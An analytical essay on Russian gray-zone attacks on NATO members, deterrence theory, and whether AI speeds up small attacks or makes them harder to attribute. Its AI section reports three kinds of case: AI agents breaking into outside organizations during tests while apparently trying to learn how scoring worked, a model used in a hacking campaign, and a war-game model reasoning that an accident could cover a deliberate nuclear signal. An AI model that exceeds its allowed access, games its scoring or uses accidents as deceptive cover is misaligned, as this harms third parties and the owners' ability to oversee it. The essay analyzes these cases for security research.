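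When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine's government was only days old and its troops there barely resisted. Western governments responded with sanctions. Putin said a year later that he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert, but this probably did not keep Western armies away, since no Western government had promised to send troops.

Russia has not seized any land from a NATO member. That is some evidence that the guarantee limits what Russia attempts, but Crimea was also an unusually easy target. Russia already had a naval base and thousands of troops there, most of the population was ethnically Russian, and the government in Kyiv had just collapsed. Russia would not have all of these advantages in any NATO member.

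### Drones and missiles over Poland

Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of September 9–10, 2025. *NATO shoots down Russian drones in Polish airspace* (Lendon, Yee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 19 intrusions and that the interior ministry had found 16 drones by later that day. Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down, the first shots NATO had fired since the full-scale war began. Prosecutors identified several as Russian Gerbera drones and found no explosives.

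Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski argued that one or two drones might malfunction but that 19 accidents defied imagination. That reasoning is strong if each drone went astray independently, but weaker if one cause, such as jamming or a programming error, could have diverted many at once. Russia's defense ministry said it had planned no strikes in Poland and that the drones it used could fly no more than 700 kilometers. It also offered to consult its Polish counterpart, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Poland seeks NATO consultations after downing Russian drones*. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte called the incursion reckless whether or not it was intentional. Poland invoked Article 4, and NATO started Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen its eastern defenses.

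On July 30, 2026, a missile fell near Tarnawa-Kolonia, in Poland's Lublin region. Prosecutors soon confirmed that it was a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile made near Moscow earlier that year. A Ukrainian pilot had been chasing it but turned back 20 seconds before the border. A Polish deputy defense minister told reporters that the pilot had no permission to enter Poland and that a Polish F-16 might have shot him down if he had crossed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Kh-101 missile that fell in Poland was manufactured in 2026*.

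Three more objects crossed the border on November 20, during one of Russia's largest attacks on Ukraine. They fell near Nowy Lipowiec, Rudnik nad Sanem and Mołodycz, and hurt nobody. Polish officials first described them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone. Two days later, prosecutors said all three were Kh-101 missiles made in the last quarter of 2026 in Dubna, near Moscow (Reuters' *Three Russian missiles flew into Poland Friday, prosecutors say* (2026)). Many reports from the first day therefore mistakenly describe one of the missiles as a drone.

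Poland didn't fire at the objects because it had only about three minutes and its radar showed their speed but not what they were, according to UNN's *Poland explained why the military did not shoot down Russian aerial targets* (2026). A Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to shoot at one but couldn't confirm the target in bad weather, according to a Kyiv Post report cited in The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026).

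### Whose missiles, and why they came

Tusk called the November incident an intentional provocation. The strongest evidence for this is the timing. The incursion came on the "VIP day" of a military exercise at Nowa Dęba, when several defense ministers were there or on their way. The exercise, about 35 kilometers from where one missile fell, brought together 5,000 to 6,000 soldiers from countries that might send troops to Ukraine after the war. Antena 3's *ISW* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, concluded that Russia had crossed the border deliberately to test NATO and discourage support for Kyiv.

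The exercise lasted two weeks, so a raid on a random day would have had a 1 in 14 chance of falling on VIP day. But people would probably also have been suspicious of a missile that landed on the opening day or near another base. Russia also had a separate reason to attack that night. Hours earlier, Putin had vowed to retaliate for Ukrainian strikes on the bridge to Crimea, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Putin After Defending His 'Little' Mistakes*. Ukraine's air force counted 84 cruise missiles in the barrage, and with so many in the air, some could have gone astray.

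IBTimes UK's *Russia Sends Three Kh-101 Cruise Missiles Into Polish Airspace* (2026) reports that the debris established what the missiles were and where they came from, but not whether anyone had aimed them at Poland. Investigators recovered control components at Nowy Lipowiec, according to Defence24's *Not drones. Three Kh-101 missiles struck Poland*. These components might reveal the programmed route, which would be much better evidence of intent than the date.

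NATO blamed Russia, but Rutte's first statement, quoted in caleaeuropeana.ro's *Mark Rutte denunță „încălcări grave” ale spațiului aerian polonez* (2026), left open whether the incident was deliberate. He called it dangerous and a consequence of Russia's war. Antena 3 reports that he later agreed with Tusk that the timing was no coincidence.

President Trump said that Putin had landed drones and "a couple of little missiles" in Poland by mistake. Some outlets reported that he was dismissing the November missiles as an accident, but he spoke hours before that incident became public and was referring to earlier ones. His remark still gave Moscow an excuse it could have used.

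Russia chose a less plausible one. On November 24, its ambassador in Warsaw, Georgy Mikhno, told reporters that the missiles were not Russian, as iDNES.cz's *Ruský velvyslanec byl předvolán na polské ministerstvo kvůli ruským střelám* reports. He added that Poland had presented no convincing evidence of where they came from. After the drones of 2025, Moscow had mainly denied targeting Poland, but this time it denied that the weapons were its own, even though prosecutors had established when and where they were made. One possible reason is that admitting an accident would invite demands for an apology and for safeguards against another.

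Poland did not invoke Article 4 over three cruise missiles in 2026 (UNIAN's *Poland Urges NATO to Step Up Defense*), although drones without explosives had led to formal consultations in 2025. NATO's council still held an emergency meeting, and the alliance sent an early-warning aircraft to Poland. The response therefore changed less than the procedural difference suggests, though it resembles the case of Schelling's wading child, whose parents objected a little less to each new step.

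Governments were right to examine the debris before blaming anyone, as an earlier case shows. In 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland concluded that it was a Ukrainian air-defense missile that had malfunctioned.

### Leipzig and Kaliningrad

Sabotage takes longer to trace than a missile launch. On the night of August 4–5, 2026, someone landed a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig airport. The detonator was apparently defective. On September 1, the German government publicly blamed Russia, citing police and intelligence findings and the attackers' methods. RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport* describes the attack as part of a long campaign to destabilize Europe. Germany closed the Russian consulate in Bonn and a Russian cultural center in Berlin. Moscow denied involvement.

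A joint investigation by The Telegraph and Welt am Sonntag named a Russian biker with links to a military intelligence officer as a possible organizer (summarized in Fakti's *Leipzig Airport Attack Explosives Were Transported to Germany via Bulgaria* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with American intelligence, reported that Putin had ordered more sabotage against NATO countries that summer (UA.News' *Russia has warned Germany* (2026)). The attempted attack is well established, and the German government has officially found Russia responsible, but the details of who gave the orders still depend on unnamed sources.

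| Incident | Time until officials named Russia | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Same day | Whether Russia meant them to cross |
| Missile near Lublin, July 2026 | About a day | How it came to cross |
| Explosive drone at Leipzig, August 2026 | Nearly four weeks | Whether Russia was behind it |
| Missiles in Poland, November 2026 | Same day; two days to identify all three | Whether Russia meant them to cross; Russia also disputed their origin |

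There is less evidence for the alleged plot near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. On November 18, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that Russian agents had planned to stage an attack there, kill many people and blame Ukraine. One of its sources compared the plan to the Gleiwitz incident of 1939, which Nazi Germany staged as a pretext for invading Poland. Poland had already sent about 180 riot police and a counterterrorism unit to the border, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'The goal was to halt aid to Ukraine'*.

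The Polish government confirmed that it had acted against a threatened Russian provocation. It did not confirm the plan to frame Ukraine, which Libnanews' *Kaliningrad* (2026) correctly treats as unproven. Tusk had said on November 3 that he could not be certain about the provocation. If it was real, the police may have prevented it, but the border would also have been empty if nobody had planned to come.

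In September, Russia also issued nuclear warnings about Kaliningrad. Lautman, in *Why Is Russia Manufacturing a Story About NATO Preparing to Blockade Kaliningrad?*, quotes a diplomatic note saying Moscow would be ready to use all its forces, "including nuclear weapons," if NATO tried to cut the region off. Rutte told Russia to stop making nuclear threats, and NATO said its activities posed no danger to Russian territory. Korybko, in *Ukraine, Not Russia, Plotted A Gleiwitz-Like False Flag Provocation In Kaliningrad*, is much more sympathetic to Moscow but also reports such warnings, from Russian officials and then Putin. But he describes the trigger as an invasion, while Lautman's quotation covers a blockade. Both writers are partisan commentators, but their agreement makes it likely that Russia gave a nuclear warning. The exact threshold is less certain.

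### Would Russia take land in the Baltic states?

The usual example is Narva, an Estonian city of about 50,000 people, most of whom speak Russian. Thirty men without insignia could walk into it across the bridge from the Russian town of Ivangorod.

Those who think a seizure is a serious possibility point to what Russia has already tried. Tusk said the CIA gave him a fairly precise warning in September about events that might affect Poland. Lautman suspects that the Kaliningrad stories are preparation for a pretext. In early 2025, Danish military intelligence estimated that Russia could be ready for a local war with a neighbor within six months of the fighting in Ukraine ending or freezing. A small seizure would need far fewer troops than a war, so Russia might not have to wait.

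Korybko argues that Putin has repeatedly avoided escalating against NATO and fears an attack on Kaliningrad too much to provoke one. Estonia's foreign intelligence service also judged in early 2026 that Russia did not intend to attack a NATO member in the coming year. Its judgment deserves more weight than Korybko's because Estonia has good reason to take the danger seriously, but the assessment predates the events of the autumn. Estimates of Russia's capabilities and of its intentions can both be right.

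ISW thinks Russia uses strikes, covert operations and provocations to weaken European support for Ukraine. Russia can pursue that aim with arson and stray missiles, which it can deny and stop at any time. If its soldiers held part of Narva, it would struggle to deny this for long, and the seizure might unite the alliance. More sabotage and airspace violations therefore seem considerably more likely than a land seizure. Russia would have more reason to seize land if its main aim were to show that Article 5 was worthless, because then the size of the territory would hardly matter.

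### Two shoals in the South China Sea

China has tested the Philippines, an American ally, in a similar way at sea. Like Article 5, the 1951 mutual defense treaty between the United States and the Philippines lets each side decide how to respond to an armed attack.

In April 2012, Chinese and Philippine ships confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the main Philippine island. The Philippines withdrew its ships in June after American diplomats tried to arrange a mutual withdrawal. Chinese ships remained, and China has controlled access since. Nobody fired a shot, so it was difficult to call the confrontation an armed attack.

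At Second Thomas Shoal, by contrast, the Philippines deliberately ran an old warship aground in 1999 and put a few marines on board. Chinese vessels have blocked supply boats and fired water cannon at them. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard personnel carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. A senior Philippine official first suggested the clash was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, although the defense secretary later called it a deliberate use of force. The Philippines had at first offered the kind of excuse an attacker might make, perhaps to avoid having to ask for American help.

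The marines were still on the ship after that clash. China took the shoal that had no garrison and only harassed the one that did, as we would expect from brinkmanship. Two shoals are very little evidence, though, and China may have found it easier to wait for the ship to rust away.

### Can a tripwire close the gap?

In 2017, NATO put a multinational battlegroup in each of the three Baltic states and in Poland. Each had roughly a thousand soldiers, too few to stop a Russian army. NATO governments hoped that if a Russian attack killed British, Canadian or German soldiers, those countries would enter the war.

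In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue that history gives little support to the idea that small deployments deter attacks. A small force can't keep an attacker from taking what it wants, so the attacker may still expect a successful fait accompli. The soldiers' deaths also may not bring their country into the fight. To deter an attack, they think, a force has to be large enough to change the local balance of power. About 500 American military advisers were in South Korea when the North invaded in 1950. After a bombing killed 241 American service members in Beirut in 1983, the United States withdrew its troops within months. Neither force was a pure tripwire, but the two cases show that the presence of Americans doesn't always deter an attack and that their deaths don't always draw the United States further in.

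In *The Tripwire Effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward gave Americans descriptions of hypothetical attacks abroad and varied whether American troops had died. The deaths did little to increase support for military action, which weakens the claim that public anger would force a president to fight. But real deaths might move the public more than hypothetical ones, and a president might act to protect alliances even without public demand. An attacker might also hold back because it believes that killing American troops would bring the United States into a war, whatever the surveys find.

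Defenders of tripwires usually point to West Berlin. About 12,000 American, British and French soldiers served there, deep inside Soviet-controlled territory. Schelling asked what they could do against the forces around them and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." The Soviet Union never tried to take the city by force. It blockaded the city in 1948, and East Germany built the wall in 1961, but both measures left it to the Western powers to shoot first.

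Berlin is a good counterexample to the claim that tripwires never work, but it doesn't show that a small garrison is enough. The city had more than two million people, and several American presidents had staked their reputations on it. An attacker would also have had to confront the soldiers stationed there. In Estonia, the British-led battlegroup is based at Tapa, more than 100 kilometers from Narva. Thirty men could occupy a building in Narva without seeing an allied soldier, and NATO would then have to decide whether to go and fight them.

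### Stopping an incursion, or undoing it

One alternative is forward defense, keeping enough forces at the border to make an attack fail. In the illustrative version of Schram's model, a protector with a 90 percent chance of winning would fight for a stake as small as 1.1, so the protector that valued the bridge at 2 would now defend it. Stronger local forces can therefore make a promise believable even if the protector values the ally's land no more than before.

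The size of the force needed depends on the attack. In *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (2016), David Shlapak and Michael Johnson of the research organization RAND reported war games in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn or Riga within 60 hours. They estimated that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, could prevent such a quick defeat. Those brigades would do little about an incursion by thirty men, which border guards and armed police are better suited to handle. Police are also less threatening to Russia, which might see several armored brigades near St. Petersburg as preparation for an attack and put its own forces on higher alert.

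Poland wants to apply the same idea in the air by shooting down missiles over Ukraine before they reach the Polish border. At 800 kilometers an hour, a missile takes seven and a half minutes to cover 100 kilometers, so being able to intercept missiles from that far inside Ukraine would more than triple the three minutes Poland had in November. It would also let Poland stop a missile without first deciding whether Russia had aimed it at Poland.

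NATO members disagree about the plan. On December 2, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he saw no reason for controversy, and Lithuania, Canada and Romania were among its supporters. Belgium and Sweden opposed it, according to a Politico report cited in UA.News' *The Kremlin has threatened Poland with a symmetrical response*, and Rutte said there was no consensus. The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the idea "extremely confrontational" and said Russia would have to take "symmetric measures", but didn't say what they would be (UNN's *The Kremlin threatened Poland with retaliatory measures* (2026)). The main danger is that Russia might fire on the Polish aircraft or launchers involved, which would put Poland in direct combat with a nuclear power. Intercepting only missiles on course for Poland would limit that danger, but cruise missiles can turn, so it isn't always clear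 where they are headed.

If border guards fail to stop the thirty men, the defender can try to retake the town. A mobile force can cover many towns, which makes it cheaper than a garrison in each one. It has to arrive before the attackers bring reinforcements and, ideally, before Moscow claims the place as Russian territory, which took 19 days in Crimea. A formal claim might make a counterattack more dangerous, but it would not necessarily make Russia's nuclear threat more credible. In September 2022, Russia declared that it had annexed Ukraine's Kherson region, but it did not use nuclear weapons when Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson that November.

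Reversing the incursion is riskier than stopping the men at the bridge, because allied soldiers have to start the fighting. The risk is lower if they stay in Estonia and don't attack Russian territory, as India stayed on its own side at Kargil. But Russian artillery in Ivangorod could easily reach Narva. If it opened fire, the allies would have to accept the losses or attack the guns inside Russia.

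NATO could also apply conventional coercion, hurting Russia elsewhere until it withdrew. It might stop Russian ships in the Baltic or threaten to isolate Kaliningrad. This would let the alliance use its advantages instead of fighting where Russia is strongest. It is probably the most dangerous of these options, because closing off Kaliningrad would turn a dispute over one town into a threat to a region of about a million people and some of Russia's nuclear-capable weapons. The wording Lautman quotes from Russia's September note appears to cover exactly this response. Moscow may have wanted to deter a blockade, but it may also have sincerely feared one.

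### Responding below Article 5

Most of what Russia did to NATO members in 2025 and 2026 was too minor for any of these military responses. For such attacks, *Legal Deterrence by Denial* proposes making operations harder to carry out instead of threatening to punish them later. Governments would define gray-zone aggression in international law, criminalize the methods it relies on, and build shared systems for intelligence and law enforcement. Moscow could still order sabotage, but it would have more trouble recruiting saboteurs and moving them across borders.

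Shared investigations could also speed up attribution. Germany took nearly four weeks after Leipzig to accuse Russia publicly. A permanent allied team that already had access to police files, radar data and captured components might have needed less time, and other governments would find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that their own experts had helped reach. An investigation is unlikely to provoke Russia into a military response, but a fast finding could be wrong, and several governments would then be committed to the mistake. More evidence can also sometimes weaken deterrence, as the model by Baliga and colleagues showed. A joint team would probably not have identified the November missiles any faster than the Lublin prosecutors did, or learned why they had crossed the border.

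European governments could agree in advance on what they will do once they have attributed an attack. Germany closed a consulate after Leipzig. Estonia decided to close its road crossings with Russia after attributing an attempted arson at a drone manufacturer to Russian military intelligence. Each mostly acted alone. If twenty governments closed consulates or crossings together, Russia would lose much more, and it would gain less by targeting one small country.

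Two existing arrangements could support such a plan, and neither requires Washington to agree that an incident was deliberate. Article 42(7) of the European Union's treaty obliges members to help "by all the means in their power" if another member suffers armed aggression. France invoked it after the Paris attacks of 2015. Its wording is stronger than NATO's, but the EU has no military command comparable to NATO's. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European countries, can act without waiting for NATO to reach consensus. It could, for example, escort ships or guard cables.

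Even mild measures can bring threats. Lautman's *Russia Threatens Estonia With "Open War"* reports that after Estonia announced it would close its border, Russia's foreign ministry warned that Estonian actions were close to unleashing "an open war." The ministry also accused Estonia of letting Ukrainian drones use its airspace, which Estonia denied. Sanctions and closed crossings don't put soldiers in contact, so they are less likely than interception or a counterattack to start a war by accident. An automatic response would be riskier, because the kind of staged attack Baliga warned about could trigger it.

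A published list of responses might also help Russia work out which attacks are worth the penalty. If the penalty for arson were losing one consulate, Moscow might accept that. Governments could make this calculation harder by increasing the penalty for each repeated attack and keeping the most severe measures secret. They would also have to say clearly that a European response doesn't replace Article 5. Otherwise Russia could conclude that NATO wouldn't fight over anything on the list.

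## Does AI make small attacks faster or harder to attribute?

Poland had about three minutes to respond to the missiles that crossed its border in November 2026. Software trained on radar data might have identified them sooner and given Poland more time to decide. Similar software might help an attacker find an unwatched stretch of border. AI could therefore help either side in a small attack. It could change how fast things happen, which mainly affects the risk of escalation, or how well the attacker can hide, which mainly affects whether the defender can punish anyone.

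### Two effects of speed

AI could speed up the search for an unguarded bridge, the defender's discovery that someone has taken it, and the fight to get it back, but it would not get thirty men across a river much faster.

In Schram's model, the nuclear danger accumulates as long as fighting continues, so ending a fight sooner makes it safer. But he also expects the danger at any given moment to be greater when states automate their launch decisions or leave them to local commanders. He leaves the effects of rushed decisions to later research, but extending his formula shows that AI makes a war more likely to turn nuclear if it multiplies the danger at any given moment by more than it multiplies the rate at which fighting ends conventionally.

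The table applies this to the earlier illustrative numbers, with evenly matched forces and the other costs of fighting unchanged.

| What AI changes | Chance that a war turns nuclear | Smallest stake worth fighting for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 5.5 |
| Fighting ends four times as fast | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| Fighting ends four times as fast, and the hazard is four times as high | 2.4% | 5.1 |
| Fighting ends four times as fast, and the hazard is ten times as high | 5.9% | 12.6 |

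If AI makes fighting faster with no extra hazard, the nuclear risk over a bridge worth 3 to each side rises from zero to 0.6 percent, because both sides would fight for a bridge that the defender would otherwise give up without a war. But the defender could also deter an attacker that values the bridge at less than 1.4, which it couldn't do without AI.

If the hazard grows tenfold, the defender stops fighting for anything worth less than 12.6, so an attacker can take much more without a fight. Nobody knows the real multipliers, and they depend on different technologies. Drones and targeting software affect how fast a battle ends, while early-warning and command systems affect the nuclear hazard, so a government could speed up its infantry without changing its missile forces.

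### Which states would automate?

Whether a government automates its missile forces may depend on how secure they are. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear strike has little reason to accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed. The reason is stronger for a state that fears losing its weapons, or losing a conventional war before its leaders can react. Such a state might decide to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or authorize officers in advance to fire. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

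If he is right, the hazard could rise most where Kapur's mechanism already operates, because a weaker state with a vulnerable arsenal would have reason both to make small seizures and to automate. But automation would also make the state's own seizures more dangerous, which might discourage them.

People can also trust a machine too much. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other reliable indicators contradicted it. Horowitz expects this problem to be worst when a technology is new and people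 think it works better than it does. Later, commanders may trust it too little and ignore it when it could have exposed a false alarm.

Horowitz also gives reasons to worry less. Faster detection of a launch could give leaders more time to think, armed forces want reliable weapons, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but human control would not have helped in 1983 if Petrov had believed his screen. Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle this, so his claim about second-strike confidence is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

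An AI system can cause problems even when it works as designed. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) is most concerned about inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but does not realize how threatening its action will look. AI may misread such an action because its training data has gaps, since governments keep many past nuclear scares secret. Rivals also define deterrence differently. In Russian doctrine, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous effort, in peace and war, that combines military and non-military pressure. A warning system built on Western assumptions might classify some of that pressure as preparation for an invasion.

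Zatsepina accepts that AI could also improve analysis, train leaders for crises and help verify arms control agreements. She thinks these benefits require more openness and trust than nuclear rivals now have. Her study is conceptual, so it describes what could go wrong but not how often it would.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that gray-zone activity using AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual intermediate steps. That seems more likely for a cyberattack on a military network than for the seizure of a bridge, because an army has little reason to connect the software that monitors a border town to its nuclear command.

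### Suspects, noise and false evidence

Generous and colleagues also worry that AI could help create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that take a long time to appear. They suggest it could also produce disinformation that hides who was responsible. They don't estimate how likely any of this is.

AI could lengthen the list of suspects by reducing the skill, money and time an attack requires. Suppose someone disables the cameras on the bridge an hour before the thirty men arrive. The neighboring state is the obvious suspect if only its intelligence service could have done it, but it can blame a criminal gang if a gang could have done it with rented software. As in the model by Baliga and colleagues, each additional plausible attacker makes the others somewhat harder to blame.

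An attacker could also use software to set off false alarms on two hundred bridges every night for a month, until the guards stopped checking. On the night of the seizure, the real alarm would look the same as the false ones.

The ability to forge evidence would make real evidence less convincing, even if nobody used it. At Kargil, India persuaded other governments partly with a recording of Pakistan's army chief discussing the operation. A government caught the same way today could say that a computer had imitated the general's voice. Suppose the defender is 25 percent sure that its neighbor is guilty, then obtains a recording that would turn up 90 percent of the time if the neighbor were guilty and 1 percent of the time if it were innocent. The recording makes the defender about 97 percent sure. If the possibility of forgery raises the 1 percent to 20 percent, the same recording makes it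 only 60 percent sure. In the earlier example, 60 percent was enough for sanctions but not for shelling a barracks.

But AI can help investigators. Horowitz describes how algorithms could combine surveillance from many sources to follow moving targets in nearly real time. Similar software could compare faces, vehicles and radio signals from the bridge with years of stored footage. It could also search for signs of forgery, although forgers would adapt.

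AI probably gives attackers a bigger advantage over investigators in a cyberattack than in a river crossing. Code can come from anywhere, but thirty men need boots, trucks and somewhere to sleep, and they may leave fingerprints. Polish prosecutors identified the November missiles from wreckage, which is much harder to fake than a recording. AI would be less help in showing whether anyone had aimed them at Poland.

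### When the owner doesn't know

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September. The attackers used its Claude model against about thirty organizations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at a pace human hackers could not match, while people stepped in at a few decision points. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

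AI made this campaign faster but not untraceable. The attackers used a company's AI service, so the company could study records of what they had done. An attacker that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers would not leave such records with a company.

The incidents of 2026 raise a different problem. From July 11 to 13, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organization which investigated the attack, reported on August 26 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

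On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. In both cases, the system's owner learned only afterward that the system had entered someone else's network.

For deterrence, this shows only that an owner may not know what its AI system did, or have intended it. If a government's system did something similar, the government's first denial could be sincere but wrong. Tracing the attack to a government computer would establish who owned the system, but not whether anyone had ordered the attack.

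A government that deliberately sent a swarm of drones over a border could also blame the software for choosing the route, and the defender would need the system's instructions and logs to disprove this. The excuse wouldn't work for the thirty men, because a software fault couldn't send infantry across a river. These cases also involved companies that investigated and published their findings, and a military might do neither.

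Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would give governments a place to share information about military systems that use machine learning. This might help a government prove that it had made an honest mistake, for instance by handing over the logs. A government that refused to share them would look more suspicious, although it might only be protecting military secrets.

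### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Some researchers have tested how AI models handle escalation by putting them in charge of imaginary states. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

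In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some games had a deadline, while others could run for up to 40 turns.

Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, from alerts and posturing upward, where he could see the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time, and only 18 percent of the time after battlefield use of nuclear weapons or worse. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

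The rules partly explain this, because the side that escalated further in each turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that conceded could therefore expect to lose territory. The games also began with a crisis already under way, so they tested compellence and could not show how many challenges a nuclear threat would have prevented. The 25 percent figure would also be more informative alongside the rate at which opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

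Payne's results on accidents are more relevant to small, deniable attacks. The program sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one. It disclosed the accident to that model but showed the opponent only the action. Such accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. In one case, Claude reasoned that an earlier accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear signal, because its opponent would see both as part of a plan. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately once. The risk of accidental escalation resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, although Payne wrote the chance into the rules.

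GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline. Its typical peak rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline, on a scale where 450 was the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 was all-out nuclear war. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time available to think, so this result doesn't show that speed is dangerous. With a deadline, a losing player knew it was about to lose for good. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

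### A larger test with milder answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) used single questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear power to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

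Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of the escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended actual use less than 2 percent of the time. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of Payne's games. This rate is higher partly because it counts whole games, each containing many decisions. The games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. To reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. Payne's rules and scenarios probably explain much of the remaining difference.

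The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average rate of nuclear options was 31 percent when the models advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences may be strategically appropriate, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made less difference, raising the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

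### What the games say about governments

Neither study is strong evidence about how governments would behave. A model has no cities to lose, no voters, and no generals who might refuse an order. Its training text includes a great deal of Cold War writing about nuclear strategy, so it may be repeating theories that the games then appear to confirm. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Payne's 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Models were also significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, according to an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that Payne cites.

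The studies are better evidence about software that advises officials. Suppose two officers ask the same model what to do about the bridge, and it recommends sending infantry to one and making a nuclear threat to the other. A commander who saw both recommendations would probably distrust them, but an officer who asked only once would see nothing wrong. Even this evidence applies only to the model versions tested, and companies release new ones every few months.

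### Deniability as a brake

The added danger may also be small. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk that smaller conflicts, including proxy wars, draw in the great powers. But they name several things that could limit this risk: proxies still let their sponsors deny involvement, governments managed many such crises during the Cold War, and AI might help manage future ones.

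Their model estimates the risk of a great-power war by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join opposite sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often attempts to calm things down fail. In an invented example with one such conflict a year and 30, 10 and 10 percent for the other three figures, the risk is 0.3 percent a year. If AI raises each of those three figures by a fifth, the risk becomes about 0.5 percent.

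The increase is small in any one year, but over a decade it would raise the total risk from about 3 percent to 5 percent. Kempkey and colleagues say they judge only the direction of a change, not its size. They concede these limits even though they argue overall that researchers pay too little attention to smaller wars and should take the danger more seriously.

They also warn that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times could erode the deniability that once helped sponsors restrain their proxies. If so, better attribution would make punishment easier, but it would also make it harder for two governments to ignore a clash that neither wants to enlarge. Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots over Korea, but it could hardly have done so if amateurs had used software to match the pilots' voices and posted the results online within an hour. A defender that wants to punish small attacks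 without being pushed into a larger war would prefer evidence that arrives quickly but stays private until its government decides what to do.

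## Could AI bring dominance without crossing a nuclear threshold?

AI might help a state seize a bridge, but a lasting lead in AI could gain it far more. Suppose one nuclear power's AI is two years ahead of its rival's. Over the next decade, the leading power's companies undercut the rival's exporters, its hackers copy designs from the rival's arms factories, and its drones crowd the rival's ships out of disputed waters. Smaller countries nearby turn to the leading power for loans and protection. The rival's nuclear missiles still work, but none of these losses gives it a good occasion to threaten to use them.

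The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. A state can turn a lead in AI into power in small steps.
2. No single step justifies nuclear retaliation.
3. Rivals can't see the steps, or prove who took them, in time to respond.
4. The steps together leave the rivals subordinate, even though their nuclear arsenals survive.

If all four are true, a state could use salami tactics to gain dominance over another nuclear power.

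### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

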